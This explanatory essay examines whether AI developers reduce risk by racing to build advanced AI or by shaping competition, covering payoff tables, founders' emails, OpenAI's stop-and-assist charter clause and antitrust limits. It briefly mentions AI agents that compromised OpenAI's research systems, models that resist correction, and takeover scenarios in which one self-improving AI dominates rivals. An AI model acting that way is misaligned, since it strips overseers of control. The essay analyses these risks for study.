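# Can AI developers reduce the risks of advanced AI by racing to build it, or by shaping the race through the market?

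## What does racing to make AI safer mean?

People who thought artificial intelligence (AI) was dangerous founded several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They expected others to build the technology regardless, and concluded that the outcome would be better if careful people took part. Racing to make AI safer refers to the strategies based on that conclusion. One is to build the most powerful systems first and so control how people develop and use them. Another is to succeed as a business and use that position to push competitors to adopt safer practices. Critics reply that each additional competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and that hurrying is a large part of the danger.

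A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, first on huge amounts of text and other data and later on practice tasks, until the model performs well. This takes specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce researchers. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards, and either sells access to it or keeps it for its own staff. Sales and investment fund the next model. Safety work is what a developer does to make its models less likely to cause harm, and it takes money, computing power, staff and time. Some of this work also improves the product, since customers want a model that does what they ask. But much of it needs the same chips and people as work on new capabilities, and long testing delays a release.

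Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means roughly the same thing, and superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the terms "powerful AI" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thinks it will probably arrive if past trends hold for another year or two. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a stricter test, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

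People fear different things from such systems. Developers could lose control of a model that pursues aims nobody intended and resists correction. Criminals or states could misuse one to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Whoever controls the best systems could gain power that no court or parliament can check; Amodei warned in June of a "surprise seizure of power". His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, and adds that a commercial race to the bottom can make them worse.

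### How a race works

A race is a contest in which each developer gains by reaching a capability before the others and may trade safety for speed. AI development has the conditions for a race. Developers gain by being early because the company with the best model attracts customers, recruits and investors. The finance writer Pejic (2026) observes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that, at the frontier, cash often turns directly into better models. The cost of training keeps the number of competitors small, so each watches the others and reacts. They also share the danger, because a pathogen designed with one company's model would infect the other companies' customers too.

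A small example shows how this can go wrong even when nobody involved is reckless. Take two equally able companies, A and B. Each can keep up its safety work or cut it to move faster. The market is worth 12 units. If both move at the same speed they split it, 6 each. If only one of them cuts, it arrives first and takes 10, leaving 2. Every company that cuts also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt both; say that each cut costs each company 3 units on average. Subtracting the losses from the sales gives this table (the numbers are invented, and only their order matters much):

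| | B keeps up safety work | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps up safety work** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A cuts safety work** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and 7 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets −1 by being careful and 0 by cutting. So A does better by cutting whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both cut, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 6. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Both being careful is not an equilibrium, because either company could go from 6 to 7 by cutting. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

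The problem arises because each company bears only part of the loss it causes. When A cuts, it gains 4 units of sales and bears 3 units of expected loss, so the cut looks worthwhile to A. The other 3 units of loss fall on B. If the loss to each company were above 4, neither would cut, because its own loss would outweigh the extra sales. A large enough danger to the companies themselves can therefore remove the problem without outside help. The table understates the harm, though, because it leaves out everyone except the two companies.

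Most experts think people outside the race to build AI bear much of its risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing the risks. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely. It tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

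The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, and the second is a much lower bar. The percentages are also opinions that nobody can check against past frequencies. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics wasn't among them. This result may be more informative, because the panel seems to have thought people could do something about the race.

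### Win, shape or slow down

What should a developer do if it fears the technology and finds itself in a table like this one?

A developer can try to reach advanced AI before less careful rivals so that it can control how the technology is built and used. Its lead must be large enough to allow time for safety work, because a company two weeks ahead can't stop for three months of safety tests and still be in front afterwards. It also needs a way to turn that lead into influence over everyone who arrives later. However, a developer that regards a rival's victory as a disaster has an extra reason to hurry, because it fears more than the commercial losses of coming second.

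The market-shaping strategy is to compete as a successful company in order to change how rivals, customers and governments treat safety. Anthropic calls its version the race to the top. It means showing that careful practice is possible and letting competition for staff and customers spread it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explicitly distinguishes this from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The strategy tries to change the payoffs in the table. Suppose customers and recruits dislike carelessness enough to shift 2 units from a company that cuts safety work to one that doesn't. A company that cuts alone now gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by staying careful. A careful company whose rival cuts gets 1, more than the 0 it would get by cutting too. Both companies therefore keep up their safety work without any agreement. Whether real customers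 and recruits care that much is an empirical question.

A company needs a strong position to use this strategy, but it doesn't have to be first. Amodei says the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, and better for the leader. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The remaining option is to slow down. A developer can do this alone while its rivals remain free to continue (unilateral restraint). It needs nobody's permission, but in the table it gets −1 if the other company presses on. Developers can also slow down together under a common rule that binds them all. In the table, this removes the "cut" option for both companies and leaves them at 6 each. A common rule requires either agreement or a government with authority over every competitor, along with some way to catch cheats. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without necessarily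 stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several leading companies endorsed it in the autumn of 2026.

Companies mix these approaches, and Amodei's November essay contains all of them. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the argument for winning the race, applied to countries instead of companies. He also defends the race to the top as the reason Anthropic exists, and asks for legislation to slow everybody down.

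OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows a similar mixture. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that around the same weekend OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The company had also practised some restraint. After discovering in July that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had compromised its research systems, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

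The same post shows that slowing one project can free computing power for others at the same company. In August OpenAI tightened security on work with a model called Astra. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of what was freed went to other models.

Outsiders may reasonably wonder which strategy a company is really following. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked for a slower one. The request could still be right, since a leader can sincerely want a slower race and also benefit from it, but the request alone is weak evidence of motive.

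### The field at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which makes the Gemini models, are the three American companies that dominate the market. Meta and SpaceX also train large models but have less influence in the market. Pejic thinks the contest is narrowing to Anthropic and Google, because Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market debut and a private share sale, while OpenAI has no similar access to public investors. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. This is an investor's view, and OpenAI is still a technical contender.

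The top companies don't hold a lead for long. In mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November 18, and 44 since the start of the year.

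Chinese developers are further back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A September estimate put openly downloadable models, many of them Chinese, three to six months behind the frontier. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. A recent change in the index's method lowered Chinese scores somewhat, so part of the gap comes from that change.

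Rankings like these cover only public models, so no competitor can be sure how far ahead or behind it is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October and had not released them by early November.

Those unreleased models matter because Anthropic's researchers use them to build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

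METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers, so competition limits what the public can check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of runaway AI progress who complained that METR's report "is missing too much". METR also cautioned, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer can grade.

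OpenAI's figures suggest the same. In its September post, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The agents generally succeeded more often as the year went on, but they still depend on people to set the priorities, judge the results and often to step in during longer tasks. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

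A doubling is probably a bigger change than it sounds, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study.) Capability depends on training compute and on better methods for using it. Compute kept growing at its old rate, so methods had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace; she allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally and computing power is fixed, making discoveries *g* times as fast requires *g*² times the labour, which here means 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own gain at around 12 times. Both numbers are uncertain, but they were reached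 in different ways and are close.

All this makes a lead worth more. If one developer is three months ahead and the pace of progress doubles, its lead amounts to six months of progress at the old pace. It also has the better research assistant for making the next advance. Theft could undo the advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps the finished model. But as long as the lead holds, the temptation to cut safety work in the payoff table grows. If the company that moves first takes 11 of the 12 units instead of 10, a company gains by cutting safety work until the expected loss to each company reaches 5, rather than 4.

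## Why would a developer who fears AI try to build it first?

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, with others made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. By December the two men and a group of researchers had launched OpenAI.

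Altman's email contains most of the argument for the winning strategy. In full it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are.
3. Whoever builds it first gains control over what follows.
4. A careful winner would use that control well.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to enter the race, even if they fear the technology, because staying out leaves control to someone more careless.

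A careful developer that enters the race lowers the overall risk of disaster by *w* × (*q* − *p*), where *q* is the chance of disaster if the likely rival wins, *p* is the chance if the careful developer wins, and *w* is the careful developer's chance of winning if it enters. With invented values of 30% for *q*, 20% for *p* and 25% for *w*, the reduction is 2.5 percentage points. Any risk that the developer adds by making others hurry must be subtracted from this reduction.

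### Where the premises come from

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, makes the fullest case that someone will build superintelligence even if one developer holds back. They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more developers keep joining. They added that stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

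Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on who develops it. In his November essay, he argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, but depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Musk feared DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016, he told OpenAI's leaders that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

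The idea that the first developer gains control owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. An AI that is good at AI research could produce such a lead by improving itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. A project that started a few months ahead could then be too far ahead to catch by the time the second one built a similar AI. Bostrom offered this as a possibility to prepare for, and he also warned that a race towards it would crowd out work on safety. But a reader could easily conclude that the right people should get there first. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should have the best AI results every year and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough funding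 OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI began.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the more modest claim that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. This is a reason to be near the front but not necessarily first, so a company that only wants to shape the market could accept it too.

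As for using control well, OpenAI promised in its charter to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly. It also promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success, and to help it instead. That promise makes sense only if another careful project's success would be just as good as OpenAI's own. Altman had first proposed, in June 2015, that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

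### Four companies

DeepMind was the first of these developers, founded in 2010. Co-founder Demis Hassabis later recalled pitching investors a two-step plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). He also hoped to keep the dangerous part of the work in one place. According to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*), Hassabis thought a single dominant project gave the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined elite scientists working on it together in a secluded research centre. Short of money and computing power, he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 after turning down Musk.

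His plan included slowing down near the end. On *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he said that as systems entered a "gray zone" before AGI, it might be best to pause work on improving their performance and analyse them in fine detail, perhaps proving things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao. One reader of the transcript doubted that he could do this from inside Google, arguing that its executives would ignore any safety committee once a lot of money was at stake.

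Competition soon limited Hassabis's options. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and *The Infinity Man* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "saw no choice but to rush forward", however much he might have wished to slow down. But according to notes on a later interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, was the best path for the last few years before AGI.

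OpenAI's founders, by contrast, meant to build the first general AI and then share it widely. In answers he drafted for a *Wired* fact-checker in 2016, Brockman reasoned that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But that January, a correspondent whose name is blacked out had warned Musk that giving the technology away might increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed, saying that openness would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware if AI improved very suddenly and a safe version was harder to build than an unsafe one. His proposal to share less of the science as AGI came closer, to which Musk answered "Yup", made the plan look much more like an ordinary attempt to win.

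OpenAI was also losing. In January 2018 Musk told its leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, thought OpenAI might be making things worse by publishing its research while too small to compete seriously, because Google could copy each advance and apply it at scale. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), he wrote that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small. He left the board that February.

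Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he and several colleagues resigned in December 2020. They founded Anthropic the following year. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Amodei had joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, but by 2016 he was wondering whether to work in it at all. He concluded that a careful company could leave the total risk lower than if it had never existed. He agrees with the argument for winning that others will build advanced AI and that their choices matter, but he puts much less weight on finishing first.

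Musk rejoined the race in March 2023, when he registered a new AI company, xAI. The same month, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he explained that he would pause advanced AI if he could but thought this unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He wanted a "maximally curious" system that sought the truth, because he thought it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without. He also thought rivals were training their models to be politically correct at the expense of honesty. He has since merged xAI into SpaceX, which *Book review* finds strange because he so often warned against a big corporation controlling AI.

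Hassabis had wanted one project. By the end of 2023, people with similar fears were running four.

### Would it happen anyway?

People who repeat that AI is coming regardless may help to bring it about. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. A government or company that hears its rivals are racing has a reason to hurry and to distrust offers of cooperation. Its rivals then see it hurrying, which confirms their own fears.

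In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace disputed the assumption that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. People have slowed or avoided several, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI is a race in the ordinary sense. If the technology is likely to kill everyone, including whoever builds it first, a developer that understands this has no reason to race.

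The founders' favourite comparison, the Manhattan Project, does little to support their case either. In his first email, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and people have often likened Hassabis's secluded centre to the original. Many physicists joined the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. Germany never came close, and the work continued after the Allies learned this. Joseph Rotblat resigned when he heard, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

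Some accidents in the recent history of AI are hard to call inevitable. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was bound to happen. The reviewer isn't convinced, and thinks Altman and Musk set it off for reasons unrelated to China.

Defenders of the winning strategy can accept much of this. Human cloning never had the customer demand that AI has, and no single company could have prevented advanced AI by declining to build it. But even if advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, the date matters, because a five-year delay would leave time for much more safety work. Leading developers partly determine that date, so "it will happen anyway" is a weaker excuse for them than for a small company far behind, which can reasonably treat the date as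 given. OpenAI's leaders seemed to recognize this in 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

### Which developer is the careful one?

Everyone involved saw someone else as the danger. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman reported that its new recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, and Musk assured the team that right was on theirs. Hassabis thought Musk had double-crossed him by attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listening to its plans and then helping to start a competitor. Within two years of the launch, Sutskever and Brockman were worried about Musk. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

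Founders have also overestimated how much they could do about safety. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety within three years, at least in broad strokes. Five years later, *Governance of superintelligence*, which he co-wrote, described making a superintelligence safe as an open research question.

Founders who sincerely want to make AI safer can still tend to overestimate their own carefulness, because people who do so are more likely to start a company. Suppose ten people consider starting an AI company to make the field safer. Some slightly overestimate how careful they are, and others slightly underestimate it. Those who overestimate it are the most likely to go ahead, so the people who become founders will tend to be overconfident. An outsider should therefore discount a founder's confidence even when the founder is honest.

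Developers still differ, and outsiders can check some of the differences, such as how thoroughly a company tests its safeguards or whether it has ever held back a profitable model. But *q* − *p* depends mostly on how each company would behave in the last months before advanced AI, when the stakes are very high and a rival is close behind. A good record from earlier years, when there was less pressure, is some evidence of that, but I expect it to make every company look more careful than it would be in those months.

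### What the winner actually gets

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. If nobody can align a superintelligence, the developer that wins the race will be the first to lose control of one. As Brockman put it in 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the arithmetic above, *p* rises until it equals *q*, so the benefit of winning is zero, however likely the careful developer is to win.

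The usual answer is that a lead gives the developer time for safety work, which its new model can help with. This was roughly Hassabis's plan, and it makes sense for a developer that has a long lead and knows it. But leads at the end of 2026 are short and hard to measure, so no developer can count on having a long one or on knowing that it does.

Short leads also weaken the claim that the first developer gains control over the others. If a second company has a similar system three months later, the winner controls its own system and little else. Bostrom's mechanism could change this by turning a small lead into a huge one, and the acceleration that METR measured inside Anthropic makes that more plausible than it was in 2014. But such rapid progress would leave the developer little time to check whether its AI is safe, so it would probably have less control over its own system.

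The winner of the race might also have to stop everyone else from competing. In October 2026 Altman described three endgames for AI to OpenAI's staff, in a talk first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes one in which a company's AI learns to improve itself. The company becomes rich enough to cut its rivals off from computing power or, in Altman's phrase, to "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI models run on). Altman called this outcome terrible and preferred an international inspectorate. 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* that some of his employees took the description as a veiled criticism of Anthropic.

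A winner that refuses to do anything of this kind leaves careless rivals free to finish their own systems. It could ask governments to stop them, or rely on its own AI for defence. Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best protections against carelessly built AI. Either approach might work, but a developer that has to depend on governments after winning could have asked for their help before it won.

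### Too much power for anyone

A developer may also fear who would control an AI that does whatever its owner wants. OpenAI's founders quarrelled over this in September 2017, while planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted control at the start, but said this would change quickly and that he would eventually have 25% of the influence on a board of about sixteen. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to becoming the dictator. They said he had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiation how much control mattered to him. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough.

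Altman returned to the problem in April 2026, after someone allegedly threw an incendiary device at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that he wrote of a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Tolkien's ring stood for the ambition to be the one who controls AGI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes his solution, which is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding that power in a decentralised way.

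If the winner shares the technology, careless and malicious people get it too, as Musk's correspondent objected in 2016. The winner then loses the means of preventing misuse, which was its reason for winning. But if it keeps control, it threatens everyone else. A possible middle course is for the winner to keep control but answer to a court, a parliament or an independent board. That arrangement has to be in place early, because nobody can easily enforce a promise against a company once it has become the most powerful organisation in the world.

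By November, Altman and Brockman had moved far from the 2015 plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even perfectly aligned AI could end up beyond human control. They reject a race with a sole winner and say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. But they still want to build smarter AI, and a month earlier Altman had reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. A company that has given up the ambition to rule can still race because it fears who else might win.

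### What would have to be true

Trying to win reduces the danger only if all of these conditions hold together:

1. Staying out would neither prevent advanced AI nor delay it by long enough to matter.
2. The developer is more careful than whoever would win otherwise, and stays that way under pressure.
3. It has a real chance of finishing first, and doesn't add more risk by hurrying the others than it removes.
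4. It can align its system in the time its lead allows, and it knows roughly how long that is.
5. It can keep careless followers from causing the disaster anyway, without seizing power to do so.
6. People outside the company can hold it to its promises after it has won.

If each condition has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 26%. That is probably too low, because some of the conditions go together. A long lead, for example, helps with both alignment and followers. The condition about time looks the weakest at the end of 2026. More safety work doesn't easily fix it, because rivals catch up during every month that a leader spends on safety instead of capabilities.

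## What did OpenAI's charter promise, and what became of the promise?

A leading AI developer that pauses for safety work loses its lead only if a rival keeps chasing it. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 offered a way around this problem with its stop-and-assist clause, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival and help it.

### The wording

OpenAI began the clause with its reason, a concern about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because the concern was about the last stage of development before AGI, OpenAI stayed free to compete as hard as it liked until that stage.

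OpenAI promised to help only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", but it defined neither term. "Value-aligned" presumably means sharing its aim of benefiting everyone. "Safety-conscious" could mean anything from employing some safety researchers to having a convincing plan for controlling a superintelligence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have probably qualified for years on the loose reading, but perhaps nobody qualifies on the strict one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who thinks the company is trying its best but is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

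The project must also come "close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI has nobody to help if it expects to finish first, and most companies in a race expect to do well. OpenAI gave only an example of "close", writing that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Two years is a sensible threshold, because help that arrives a month before AGI is built can't change much. But nobody can measure such a probability, and "success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. Two rivals could also meet this condition at the same time, and OpenAI gave no rule for choosing between them.

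The charter left everything else to "case-by-case agreements". These would have to settle whether OpenAI stops only training new models or also selling ChatGPT, whether it provides chips, researchers or money, and who controls the result.

OpenAI decides what each of these phrases means and whether the facts fit. The charter contains no deadline, penalty or outside judge, and the rival that stands to benefit has no right to demand that OpenAI keep its promise. OpenAI treated AGI differently in its agreement with Microsoft, which had money at stake. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced that provision through OpenAI's public statements and found that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026.

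Right after the stop-and-assist clause, the charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The two commitments can fit together, since OpenAI could compete for years and then step aside if someone careful was about to win, and it could offer little help if it had fallen far behind by then. But staying at the cutting edge requires investors, who expect a return. It also keeps OpenAI close behind any leader, which adds to the pressure the clause was supposed to relieve. And if OpenAI did fall behind, its managers could use the same charter to justify catching up.

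### What the promise would do if rivals believed it

The clause could make a race safer by reducing the loss from coming second. Suppose a company gets 10 units if it finishes first and 2 if it finishes second. Cutting safety work raises its chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points but adds 1 unit of expected losses from accidents. The cut brings in 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 units, more than the 1 unit lost, so the company makes it. If the runner-up instead joins the winning project and shares in its success, second place might be worth 6. The cut then brings in only 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 units, so the company keeps up its safety work. These numbers are invented, but the less a developer loses by coming second, the less it will risk to come first. Similarly, in a well-known mathematical model of AI races, less enmity between the teams means less risk.

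OpenAI's stated mission fits this logic. The company said in its charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, cites Brockman as saying that the goal is not for OpenAI to be the one that builds AGI.

The leader benefits too, because it can run safety tests without OpenAI overtaking it. How much time the leader gains depends on who else is racing. If the leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and three months ahead of Google, OpenAI's withdrawal lengthens the lead by one month. OpenAI's chips and researchers might be more valuable than that extra month, provided the leader used them for safety work and didn't simply go faster.

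A believable promise of help also gives other companies a reason to be careful, or at least to look careful. But it gives them a reason to look close to AGI too, and exaggerated claims of progress make everyone else hurry. No competitor seems to have changed its plans because of the clause.

### Why OpenAI might never act on it

The founders of these companies have distrusted one another from the start, so they will rarely agree that a rival is more careful. They also have legitimate reasons for doubt, since every leading developer has had safety failures.

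Employees and investors would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI stopped competing. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and learned how much power employees had. Nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Reuters reported at the time that, after the dismissal, the directors approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. The directors don't seem to have invoked the clause, and the staff were protesting against the dismissal. But a board that wanted to hand OpenAI's work to a competitor would need those same employees to cooperate.

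Antitrust law, which protects competition, may forbid some kinds of help. In *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined the clause under European Union law, which bans companies from making agreements that restrict competition. The ban does not cover a promise that OpenAI makes on its own. But if competitors published matching promises, a regulator could treat the exchange as an agreement, even if nobody acted on it. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause, which is unfortunate because a promise to step aside does more good when several companies make it.

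Keeping the promise creates a separate legal risk. OpenAI could slow its own research or move researchers to safety work, as long as it decided this alone and didn't discuss the timing with the leading company. Joint research is riskier, especially when both companies could soon build the technology alone and their remaining competitors are weak. The law therefore favours early cooperation, but OpenAI promised to help late in the race. Hua and Belfield also note that an agreement between two companies is more likely to be legal if they still face strong competition, but it then does less to calm the race.

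The companies could ask for an exemption by arguing that consumers gain from safer AI. They would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, while competition authorities usually assume that racing gives consumers better products.

American law raises a similar problem. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually find deals between competitors to limit output illegal without weighing their benefits. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

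### The 2025 restructuring

Before 2025 the charter had some legal force inside OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the business, and according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the operating agreement put the mission and the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating the nonprofit from the business, in a plan that didn't mention the charter. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit would become an ordinary charity working on health care, education and science.

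OpenAI (2025) defended its plans in a May letter to California's attorney general, writing that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission "in the face of intense competition" from companies seeking private gain. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had treated a fierce race in the final stages of AI development as a reason to step aside for a careful rival, but it was now using competition to justify becoming more like its rivals.

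The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise the nonprofit and could have sued to stop the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, on conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and the company had to use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General (2025) got the company to promise to publish the charter as a description of those principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

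Both states also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. If stepping aside for a careful rival counts as a safety issue, this condition removes the biggest obstacle to doing it. OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security issues."

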